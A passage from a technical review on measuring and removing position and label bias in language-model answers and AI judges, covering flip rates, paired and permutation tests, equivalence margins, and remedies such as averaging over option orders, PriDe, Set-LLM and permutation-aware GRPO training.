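Random variation between identical requests can produce a high flip rate by itself. If a model departs from its usual answer in 5% of calls, whatever the order, it will give the usual answer in all four of four calls on only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of questions, and will seem to flip on about 19%. A fair test therefore compares four relabeled requests with four identical ones, rather than with a single repeat. Mixing both kinds of request in one random sequence also prevents a change in the provider's system from affecting only one kind.

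The software that reads the answers can cause errors too. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed the rule for extracting final answers from the same model-written text, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%. If an extraction rule fails more often with one set of labels than with another, the difference will look like a label effect.

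*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presents each question's options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. It matches each returned key to its original option before comparing answers.

### How often decisions change, and where they lean

Many studies report one bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers. Ok and colleagues proved that this score is the product of the flip rate and the positional skew, as long as the set of orders is balanced.

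Stable questions, on which the choice never changes, contribute an even share of 1/4 to each letter over the four rotations. Let *F* be the flip rate, *f* the share of all answers on a given letter, and *g* the share of the flipping questions' answers on that letter. Then

*f* = (1 − *F*) × 1/4 + *F* × *g*.

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives

*f* − 1/4 = *F* × (*g* − 1/4).

This holds for every letter, so the standard deviation (SD) across the letters shrinks by the same factor:

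SD(*f*) = *F* × SD(*g*).

SD(*g*) is the positional skew. Neither it nor *F* requires an answer key.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in all four rotations.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 40 | 10 |
| Their answers on A/B/C/D | 40/20/20/20% | 85/5/5/5% |
| Positional skew | 8.66 points | 34.64 points |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.40 × 8.66 = 3.46 | 0.10 × 34.64 = 3.46 |
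| All answers on A/B/C/D | 31/23/23/23% | 31/23/23/23% |

Model X answers with each letter 60 times on its 60 stable questions. On its 40 flipping questions, which give another 160 answers, it answers A 64 times and each other letter 32 times. In total, 124 of its 400 answers are A, and each other letter gets 92. Model Y answers with each letter 90 times on its stable questions. On its flipping questions, it answers A 34 times and each other letter twice, so its totals are the same as Model X's.

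Models X and Y have the same bias score, but the order of the options can change four times as many decisions in model X as in model Y. The changes in model Y nearly always favour A. This difference affects which remedy to choose, because some corrections mainly reduce the skew towards one option, while others mainly reduce the flip rate, which is how often reordering the options changes the decision.

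Ok and colleagues found nearly the same score for Qwen2.5-72B on one benchmark and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on another, although one had a high flip rate and low skew and the other had the reverse. A related score, the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that hold the correct answer, also has the flip rate as a factor. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, this score fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the flip rate barely moved, from 55% to 53%. Judged by the score alone, reasoning would seem to have nearly solved the problem.

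The identity fails if the orders are unbalanced. If a four-option benchmark always lists the correct answer first and a model always finds it, testing the original order and its reverse puts half of the model's answers on A and half on D, although the model never flips. Ok and colleagues correct for this by using the orders and the model's choices to calculate how much unevenness stable questions contribute, then subtracting it.

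### Paired yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a model decides 200 loan applications twice, once with "approve" under A and once with "approve" under B.

| | Approves when "approve" is B | Refuses when "approve" is B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves when "approve" is A | 120 | 15 |
| Refuses when "approve" is A | 5 | 60 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 180 applications that got the same decision both times. If the layout made no difference, each of the other 20 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would happen only 4.1% of the time. Researchers usually treat anything under 5% as statistically significant, so this would count as evidence that the model approves more often when approval is labelled A.

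The pairing matters because treating paired results as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains this and uses McNemar's test, which accounts for pairing, to check whether a sped-up model has become less accurate. If the approval rates of 67.5% and 62.5% had come from two separate groups of 200 applicants, a gap of at least 5 points would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

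Random variation between repeated runs does not bias McNemar's test, because it changes decisions in both directions equally often. But the test only detects whether more decisions change in one direction than in the other. If the decisions on 15 applications changed in each direction, the test would detect no effect, even though the layout might have caused all 30 changes.

The same cancellation can happen across models. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to help people gain power or take it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the affected party. They measured each model's lean as

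(*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* and *c* count the requests whose verdict changed towards refusal and away from it. In the loan example, with approvals in place of refusals, this gives (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5. Models can lean in opposite directions, so the researchers also took the absolute value, which ignores the direction. Chance alone makes this value positive. With 20 changed verdicts and no real lean, it averages about 0.18.

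Martorell and colleagues subtracted the lean expected by chance from the lean they measured in the models. When they swapped the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 points for any type of request. But on requests that shifted power, the models' leans averaged 0.14 above chance. As a check, the researchers swapped two neutral countries, and the difference from chance was −0.004.

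### Permutation tests

A permutation test also works for scores. If the label has no effect, the labels on a text's two scores are interchangeable, so the sign of the difference between the scores is arbitrary. The test flips these signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose a label raises the scores of five texts by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points, an average of 0.3. If the label had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so there would be 32 equally likely combinations of signs. Only the all-positive and all-negative combinations give an average at least 0.3 points from zero, so the probability of a result this extreme is 2/32, or about 6%. With five texts, this probability can't fall below 5%, however large the effect is.

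*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) used 20,000 random sign patterns to compare how strongly models favoured stereotypes in English and in seven other languages. The comparison covered 70 combinations of model and language. Because 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average, Kumar corrected for the number of tests. All ten models also received the same translations, so one odd translation could affect all ten. For the main comparison, Kumar therefore averaged over the models and counted each translated item once. Likewise, an analysis should treat 24 orders of one question as a group, because they are not independent.

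A permutation test can also detect effects that go in opposite directions on different cases. The researcher sends each application twice under each label and asks whether answers differ more between labels than within them. Suppose an application gets two approvals under one label and two refusals under the other. If the label made no difference, random shuffling would separate the four answers this neatly one time in three. Five such applications would occur together with probability (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, even if some favoured one label and some the other. (This assumes that all the other applications got the same answer four times.)

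### When a test finds no difference

Suppose the 20 changed loan decisions had split 12 to 8. Coin tosses give a split at least that uneven half the time, so the result is not significant under McNemar's test. The estimated gap is 2 points, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points, which is compatible with no lean and with a lean of more than 5 points.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is small enough not to matter. They must set a margin in advance, for example 2 points in either direction, and the usual method requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside it. The interval above does not, so the test has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

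The number of cases needed depends on the margin *m* and on the share *d* of cases that get different decisions. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about

*n* = 8.6 × *d* / *m*².

With *d* = 0.10 and a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 2,150 cases. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 8,600. Singh's planning tables use 6.2 instead of 8.6. This gives an 80% chance of staying within each end of the margin, but only about a 60% chance of staying within both, so the tables understate the number needed.

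A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. All were below 5 points and the declared margin was 10, so the paper describes the versions as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A 10-point margin may suit puzzles, but in hiring it would allow a gap several times the size of the one field researchers found at large American employers.

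One way to choose a margin is to use the size of an effect that an earlier study reported. Vohra and Ravikiran used a published gap of 0.067 places in a ranking. Their hiring test could rule out an effect that large, but their lending and triage tests could not. Margins are rare, however. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precise numbers to save memory) was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

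Individual decisions can also change when the averages are equal. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A claim of invariance therefore needs a limit on both the average gap and the share of decisions that change. If none of 100 decisions changes, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system that changes 3% of its decisions would show no changes in 100 trials about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

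### Planting an effect of known size

Researchers can measure how sensitive a test is by adding a known effect to the data and running the analysis again. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their audit of names. Kumar did it with English items and reworded copies of them, where the true difference in stereotype scores should be zero. Kumar raised the scores on one side by a range of amounts and repeated the test 200 times for each amount.

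| Planted shift (on a scale from 0 to 1) | How often the test found it |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.04 | 70% |
| 0.02 | 19% |

The test raised no false alarms in 34,800 tries without a planted shift. However, the average differences between English and the other languages were only 0.007 to 0.030, a range in which the test misses most real shifts in a single model. Finding shifts of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items per language, and Kumar had about 360. A small effect that passes such a test is likely to look larger than it is, because only overestimates reach significance.

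Deliberately adding a shift to the final scores checks the statistics, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the software that builds the prompts or calculates the scores. Kumar describes three such mistakes that raise no error message, and shows that they make every difference between languages look like noise. To check the whole process, Kumar also added to the prompt a sentence asserting that stereotypes are true, and tested whether the scores rose. In a test of option letters, the equivalent would be a prompt that tells the model to choose A when it is unsure.

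### A permutation tool for Inspect

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) presents inspect_permute, a free tool that automates part of this procedure. It extends *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating language models. The tool runs each question with its options in every possible order. It then uses a chi-squared test to compare the observed counts with those expected if position had no effect, and reports the strength of the association on a scale from 0 to 1 with a confidence interval.

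Tamba argues that a single shuffle cannot measure position bias. When an answer changes after one shuffle, the cause could be the new position, something about that question's options, or random variation. Running every order separates the effect of position from the effect of content, but measuring random variation still requires repeating identical requests.

Tamba applied the tool to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects. The 24,000 calls are enough to ask each model 250 questions with the four answer options in all 24 orders. Detectable bias took two forms. In weaker models, the effect declined steadily from A to D, while in models within a narrow band of ability, it dropped only at D.

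The upper end of Tamba's detectable range, about 95% accuracy, follows partly from arithmetic. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its orders. Over four rotations, as Ok and colleagues show, the flip rate can therefore be at most

4 × (1 − accuracy).

At 98% accuracy, no more than 8% of questions can flip, and accuracy can't differ between any two rotations by more than the flip rate. The leading models all score above the detectable range on MMLU. Tamba concludes that finding no bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased". A tester needs harder questions or access to the model's probabilities, which can show a bias too weak to change the answer.

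### Other models and formats

A result applies to the model and format that produced it. Ye and colleagues had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They presented the same description of a player's character as plain prose, a list or a table. The format alone changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another leading model's rate by only 1 point.

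Vohra and Ravikiran warn that passing a test in one format does not certify a system for the formats a company's software will use. Their rankings allowed ties, for example, so their results do not cover software that forces a strict order. The safest test copies the real prompt, including its tools, reasoning setting and answer format.

### Testing groups of agents

Names often carry true information about agents, so hiding them removes that information along with the labels. Shuffling the labels, as Del Giudice and colleagues did in their voting games, separates the effect of the label from the effect of the information, as long as the shuffle breaks up the real groups. False labels can also change behaviour themselves. The agents in those games used more words about coordination under shuffled names than under true ones, so a mislabeled group is not equivalent to an unlabeled one.

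Agents in a group influence one another, so their choices are not independent evidence. Ye and colleagues ran each version of their simulations 30 times and counted each run as one observation, however many choices the agents made in it.

Average rates can look right while agents all choose alike, as they did when Ezaki and colleagues gave them one shared ID. If each of *n* agents says yes with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the share that says yes is

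*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The correlation can be estimated from how often two agents agree. If *a* is that share and *a*₀ is the share expected from independent agents, *p*² + (1 − *p*)², then

*ρ* = (*a* − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

Suppose four agents each say yes half the time and any two of them agree in 80% of runs. Independent agents would agree in 50%, so *ρ* is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The variance of their average vote is then 2.8 times as large as for four independent agents, and about the same as for 1.4 independent agents. A majority vote among them therefore protects against error much less than a vote among four independent agents would.

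A permutation test can check whether such a correlation is real. The researcher builds artificial groups by taking each agent's choice from a different run, which keeps every agent's average rate but breaks any link between agents. If the real groups agree more often than nearly all the artificial ones, the agents' choices are correlated. The researcher should shuffle choices only among runs with the same task and evidence, because agents that read the same strong evidence will agree even if no label connects them.

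## How can decisions be made independent of labels?

Hiding a label from a model removes the label's direct effect, along with any useful information it carried. Telling the model to ignore the label does little. The order of a list cannot be hidden, but averaging a model's answers over every order makes the result exactly independent of order. Averaging over just a few well-chosen orders removes most of the bias with much less computation. Developers who can change the model can also retrain it or redesign how it processes lists.

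### Asking the model to ignore the label

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly and without bias. This did not help. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy across option letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge.

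That result came from one instruction and one model from 2023, but newer models have responded similarly. In Allouah and colleagues' online shop, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 kept their position bias when told to ignore position. In Ezaki and colleagues' group task, agents that shared an ID still mostly chose alike when told to choose independently.

A likely reason is that the instruction gives the model no new information about its own bias. The model sees the options in only one order, so it has no answer from another order to compare with and can't tell how far the order has shifted its choice. The instruction also doesn't remove the position information or the model's learned preferences for certain letters.

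### Hiding the label

Software can hide authors' identities from an AI judge or a group of agents, just as a journal's editor hides them from reviewers in blind review. The coordinating program keeps a private table of which text came from which author, sends the model only the text, and matches the verdict to the author afterwards. This works with any model and needs no extra model calls.

The program has to remove every copy of the label, including those in filenames, headers and signatures. If the model needs to refer to the texts, new random codes for each request are safer than "Author 1" and "Author 2", which suggest a ranking.

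The anonymous debates that Choi and colleagues ran worked this way, and most of the agents' preference for a peer's answer disappeared.

Blinding fails when the rest of the text reveals the label. A judge model that favours writing from its own model family can still do so when the writer's name is removed, and a college club can signal race on a résumé with no name. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding for financial documents, where models often work out the company and the date from the context.

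Wu and colleagues measured how much useful information blinding can remove. Finance researchers often replace company names with placeholders such as "FIRM_1" so that a model can't use what it remembers about how a company later fared. But the name also helps a reader interpret the text. A plan to lay off 10,000 people suggests trouble at a struggling retailer and may suggest discipline at a profitable technology company. Removing the name and the number makes the two announcements read the same.

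In one study, GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company's credit. All the calls in the main test took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Its estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than its estimates from anonymised ones. When a statistical model used both sets of estimates, those from the anonymised transcripts did not significantly improve its predictions.

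Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, recovered more of the original score than keeping place names did. The researchers also asked the model to quote the evidence for its ratings, and they attributed about 41% of the loss to the model choosing different evidence and about 59% to it reading the same passage differently.

If a score changes after blinding, the name may have been biasing the judge or informing it. Wu and colleagues could distinguish the two because they knew which companies S&P later downgraded. Without such outcomes, a test condition with deliberately wrong names can help.

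In Zheng and colleagues' tests, hiding the option letters nearly eliminated gpt-3.5-turbo's uneven accuracy, but scoring whole answers instead of single letters made most of the open models less accurate. The researchers concluded that removing the letters is not a practical remedy. Removing them also leaves the order of the options unchanged.

### Averaging over orders

A program can ask the same question in several orders and average the results. Let *P*(*o* | *τx*) be the probability that a model gives option *o* when the list *x* appears in order *τ*. The average over all *n*! orders is

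*F*(*o*, *x*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ *P*(*o* | *τx*),

where the sum runs over every *τ*.

This average cannot depend on the order in which the options arrive. Suppose someone has already shuffled the list, so that the program receives *σx* instead of *x*. It then asks about the orders *τσx*. As *τ* runs through all *n*! orders, *τσ* also runs through all of them, each exactly once. The sum contains the same terms in a different sequence, so

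*F*(*o*, *σx*) = *F*(*o*, *x*).

The argument holds no matter how biased the model is, but it covers only order. Replacing the letters A to D with the digits 1 to 4 could still change the result.

The model in the earlier example rates Y slightly above X but leans towards the letter A. It gave X 55% of the probability when X was at A and 35% when X was at B. Averaged over both orders, X gets 45% and Y gets 55%, so Y wins whichever option is listed first. If the program recorded only the letter chosen each time, X and Y would tie with one win each.

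Averaging over every order guarantees exact invariance, but it takes 24 calls for four options and 120 for five. The usual compromise is to use only the *n* rotations of the list, which put each option in each position once but do not guarantee invariance. Reversing a list of four options gives four different rotations, and their average can differ. Two options have only two orders, so a judge that compares two texts needs just two calls for exact invariance. The program can treat a disagreement between the two results as a tie.

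Some simple methods remove flips without removing the bias. If a program sorted the options alphabetically before every request, their original order would make no difference. But the option whose name sorts first would always get first place, so a seller could gain by choosing a name that begins with A. Ok and colleagues point out that a majority vote over a fixed set of orders also has a flip rate of zero by construction. A flip rate of zero in such a system is therefore not evidence that the model is unbiased.

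Shuffling the options at random before a single call makes each option's chance of being chosen independent of the original order. That chance equals the option's average chance over all *n*! orders, so nobody can gain by arranging the list. Each individual decision still depends on the shuffle, so this method suits a program that makes thousands of small choices better than one that decides whether a person gets a loan.

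### How many orders are enough?

For judges that score one text against a rubric, a few random orders give most of the benefit. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of using ten calls per text: listing the scores in ten balanced orders, in ten random orders, or in the usual order ten times. Repeating the usual order serves as a control, because averaging ten scores reduces random variation even if the order never changes.

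Scores averaged over balanced orders agreed with human ratings better than scores from repeating the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gains came mainly from strongly biased judges. For gpt-oss-20b on news summaries, the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.083. Balanced and random orders gave indistinguishable results in 10 of the 12 combinations. Judges that benefited from averaging achieved about two thirds of the improvement with three orders and 85% with five.

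It may also be possible to skip the extra calls when the order makes no difference. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four judges as they compared two texts in one order. The classifiers predicted which verdicts would flip after a swap better than a baseline that did not use those states. A program could then make the second call only when a flip is likely, although it would miss some flips and need access to the judge's internal states.

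### Dividing out a letter preference

The PriDe method estimates how much a model favours each letter and corrects for it. Zheng and colleagues based it on their product model, in which a letter's probability is proportional to a prior for the letter times a belief about the content it labels.

1. Take about 5% of the questions at random and ask each one in all *n* rotations, recording the probability of every letter.
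2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Convert the averages back to probabilities that sum to 1. This is the question's estimated prior.
3. Average the priors over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

Across the rotations, each option appears under each letter once, so the beliefs about the options contribute equally to every letter's average. Averaging therefore isolates the prior, which is the only part that differs between letters.

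In the example with X and Y, the letter A had a probability of 0.551 in one layout and 0.647 in the other, and B had 0.449 and 0.353. Averaging the logarithms of each letter's probabilities and rescaling gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which is the prior used to build the example. Dividing the first layout's probabilities by this prior gives 0.551/0.6 = 0.92 for X and 0.449/0.4 = 1.12 for Y, so the corrected choice is Y, although the model's answer was X.

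With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 calls per question, compared with 4 for all rotations. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated priors were stable for samples of 2% to 20% of the questions. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

PriDe needs token probabilities because a written answer shows only which letter the model chose. A model that answers "A" may have given that letter a probability of 51% or 99%, and dividing by the prior would change the choice in the first case but probably not in the second. Gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide probabilities, so the researchers sampled 100 answers per request and used the share of each letter. With that many samples, PriDe loses the advantage of needing little computation.

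### Estimating a judge's order effect from its verdicts

For AI judges that compare many pairs, counts of verdicts can replace token probabilities. In Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, each text *i* has a score *s*ᵢ, and each judge has an order effect *b*. If *p* is the probability that the judge prefers text *i* to text *j*, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* when *i* comes first,

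log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* when *i* comes second.

If the judge has compared a pair many times in both orders, half the sum of the two left-hand sides gives the difference in scores, and half their difference gives *b*. The method can also estimate *b* when every pair appeared in only one order, if the comparisons link up suitably.

The result differs from averaging the two probabilities. Suppose the true difference in scores is 1 and *b* is 2. The judge prefers text *i* 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 61%. Without the order effect, it would prefer text *i* 73% of the time. Averaging picks the right winner but understates how strongly the judge prefers it, which matters for a leaderboard that combines many comparisons into one score.

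The model assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every pair. Zarei and colleagues' judges often favoured a different position when the source article moved within the prompt, so a developer would have to estimate *b* again for each layout. Cai and colleagues stress that a judge without position bias can still disagree with people. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, and their method uses a smaller set of human comparisons to bring the scores closer to human preferences.

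### What the corrections change

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with an averaging method proposed by Wei and colleagues, using 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. The averaging method runs each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and selects the option with the largest product. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options, and the changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages.

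| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% |
| Order and its reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% |

PriDe and the reversal method narrowed the accuracy gap by similar amounts. PriDe mainly spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters. It stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping but caused another 2.7% to start. The reversal method mainly reduced the number of flips, and only it made model rankings more stable.

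PriDe may leave so many flips because it uses one average prior for all questions, while a model's preference can differ from one question to the next. The reversal method doesn't remove a preference for the outer letters, because it moves an option at A to D and one at B to C, and vice versa. If a model gives the four letters bonuses of 3, 1, −1 and −3, each option's two bonuses add up to zero. But if the bonuses are 1, −1, −1 and 1, an option at either end gets a total of 2 and one in the middle gets −2.

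Averaging makes a model give its usual answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right. With the reversal method, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which models chose the same wrong option in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Models settled on a wrong answer for about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping, and in nine of ten such cases it was already the answer they chose most often across the orders.

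### Rebuilding how a model reads a list

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the model so that the order of a list cannot affect the output. Ordinary transformers get information about order from each token's position number and from the rule that a token can use only earlier tokens. Set-LLM removes both, then restores only the order that matters.

1. It removes the position numbers.
2. It lets every token in the prompt use information from every other. At this point the model can't tell one word order from another.
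3. It numbers the tokens again, but starts every option from the same number. If the question takes up positions 0 to 5, each option begins at 6, and the text after the list continues from a shared later number.
4. It stops the tokens in one option from directly using information from another option.

The last step keeps the words of each option together. Suppose a list contains "Paris is great" and "London is awful". The words "great" and "awful" have the same position number, so without this step the model could not distinguish this list from one containing "Paris is awful" and "London is great".

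When someone reorders the options, every token keeps its position number and can attend to the same tokens as before. Each attention layer therefore produces the same vectors in a different order, which makes the layer equivariant. The answer depends on weighted sums of those vectors, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so reordering the options doesn't change the answer. Egressy and Stühmer prove this for the whole network and any order of the options.

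The changes disrupt what a model has learned, so it needs further training. On ARC-Challenge, Google's small Gemma 2B scored 55.2% after ordinary training on the task. It scored 32.1% with steps 1 and 2 alone, 51.3% with step 3 added, and 57.8% with all four steps. The table shows results after some additional general training. The "every order" column counts a question only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested.

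| Benchmark | Ordinary model, average order | Ordinary model, every order | Ordinary model, vote over orders | Set-LLM, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (2 options) | 84.0% | 77.3% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 77.9% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| SIQA (3) | 74.3% | 64.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% |

Across five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's score averaged over orders in 18 of 20 cases. It also beat the vote in 16 of 20, although the vote took up to 24 calls per question.

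Training took one to four hours on a single high-end chip for each model and benchmark. Running the model takes about as long as before, except that it needs more precise arithmetic, which is slower. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Egressy and Stühmer used 16-bit numbers in training and saw no inconsistencies with 32-bit numbers.

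Only people who can modify and retrain a model can use the method. The tests used only multiple-choice questions and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The options also have to appear without letters or numbers, because those would give them an order again. The guarantee covers only the order of the list, so a brand name or an author's name inside an option can still affect the choice.

### Training for consistent answers

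Developers can also reward a model for choosing the same content whatever order the options appear in, without changing the model's design. Many train reasoning models with a method called GRPO. The model answers a prompt several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes those that score above their average more likely.

GRPO treats two orders of the same question as separate prompts, which can hide a position bias. Suppose a judge compares texts X and Y, X is better, and the judge always answers A, the label for whichever text comes first. Its answers are all right when X comes first and all wrong when Y does. Within each prompt all the scores are equal, so no answer is above average and the judge learns nothing.

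Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, a different team from the one behind PriDe, made two changes. They compare each answer with the average over all orders of the question, and they add a reward for agreement between orders. In their method, PA-GRPO, an answer gets 1 point if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, then 1 more if it agrees with the other order and −1 if it does not. (Small rewards for length and format matter less.)

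The judge that always answers A now scores 1 − 1 = 0 with X first and −1 − 1 = −2 with Y first. The average is −1, so training corrects this bias by making "A" more likely when X comes first and less likely when Y does.

The table shows how often two models gave the same verdict in both orders on two sets of paired answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench |
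|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 34.8% | 83.4% | 62.1% |
| PriDe | 46.2% | 16.2% | 86.1% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.6% | 56.1% | 90.6% | 74.2% |
| PA-GRPO | 88.0% | 58.3% | 91.6% | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, and the changes meant to improve consistency added only about 1 point for the larger model. Some of Llama's improvement also came from reasoning. The untrained model in the table answered directly, and its consistency on MT-Bench rose from 25% to 68% when it reasoned first. The trained model reached 85.5% without reasoning, so it had learned something that reasoning alone does not provide.

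The reward favours a consistent mistake over a flip, because a judge that picks the wrong text in both orders gets −1 + 1 = 0 each time, while one that changes its verdict with the order gets 0 and −2. On MT-Bench, Llama's consistent mistakes rose from 3% of pairs before training to 16% after PA-GRPO, while its consistently correct verdicts rose from 22% to 72%. However, consistent mistakes had already reached 15% with ordinary GRPO. *J1* (2025) avoids this incentive by giving its consistency reward only when the judge is right in both orders. *J4R* (2025) trains judges in a similar way to PA-GRPO, by treating the two orders as equivalent starting points.

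Consistency training doesn't guarantee invariance, and it may not carry over to changes that the training left out. PA-GRPO always changed an option's letter and position together. On one benchmark, the trained Llama model gave the same verdict 87% of the time when both changed, but only 63% when just the letters changed and 67% when just the order changed.

The method adds no computation when the model is in use, but training requires showing each question with its options in several orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used five of the 24 possible orders for questions with four options. On a small version of MMLU, using all 24 raised the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right from 75% to 77%, but required almost five times the computation.

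### Drawing random numbers in code

If a choice is meant to be arbitrary, the surrounding program can make it instead of the model. To send 1% of requests for human review, for instance, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each request and selects the request if the number is below 0.01. The selection can't depend on an ID number or on the model's bias toward certain digits. If the program stores the draws, an auditor can check them later.

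The model may still have to decide which cases are eligible or how often something should happen, but it can leave the random draw to code. If the model has to act on the result, the program can put the drawn number in its prompt. Ezaki and colleagues found that models follow such numbers almost every time.

A central program can also coordinate agents better than separate random draws can. In Ezaki and colleagues' group task, independent random choices had an expected loss of 0.056. A program that picked exactly one of the four agents at random would get the lowest possible loss, 0.007, every time, and would give each agent the same chance of being picked.

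When agents need roles such as "Leader" and "Follower", a program can assign them at random, anew for each task, so that no agent always gets the better role. This requires a program that all the agents accept, and agents from different companies may not have one.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the label is and whether it carries information that the decision should use.

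| Label | Remedy | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Option letters and order, for one important decision | Average over all orders, or over rotations if there are many options | Consistent mistakes; with rotations, some order effect |
| Option letters and order, for thousands of questions | PriDe combined with reversed orders, if token probabilities are available | Flips on close questions |
| Order of two texts before a judge | Ask in both orders and treat disagreement as a tie | Many ties between similar texts |
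| Order of tools, products or search results | Shuffle before each request, unless the order is a meaningful ranking | Chance in each single choice |
| Author's or model's name on a text the judge can assess in full | Hide the name | Recognisable style |
| Name that helps a reader interpret the text | Keep it, and measure its effect with false names | Some bias from the name |
| Applicant's name | Hide it, then run a paired audit on other details that signal race or gender | Signals the audit did not cover |
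| "Your own" and "another agent's" | Let only the coordinating program know who wrote what | Loss of useful information if one agent knows more |
| ID number in an arbitrary choice | Draw the random number in code | Identical draws if generators start from the same point |
| Role or number that divides work | Assign it at random and give every agent the same rule for using it | Effects of the label's wording |
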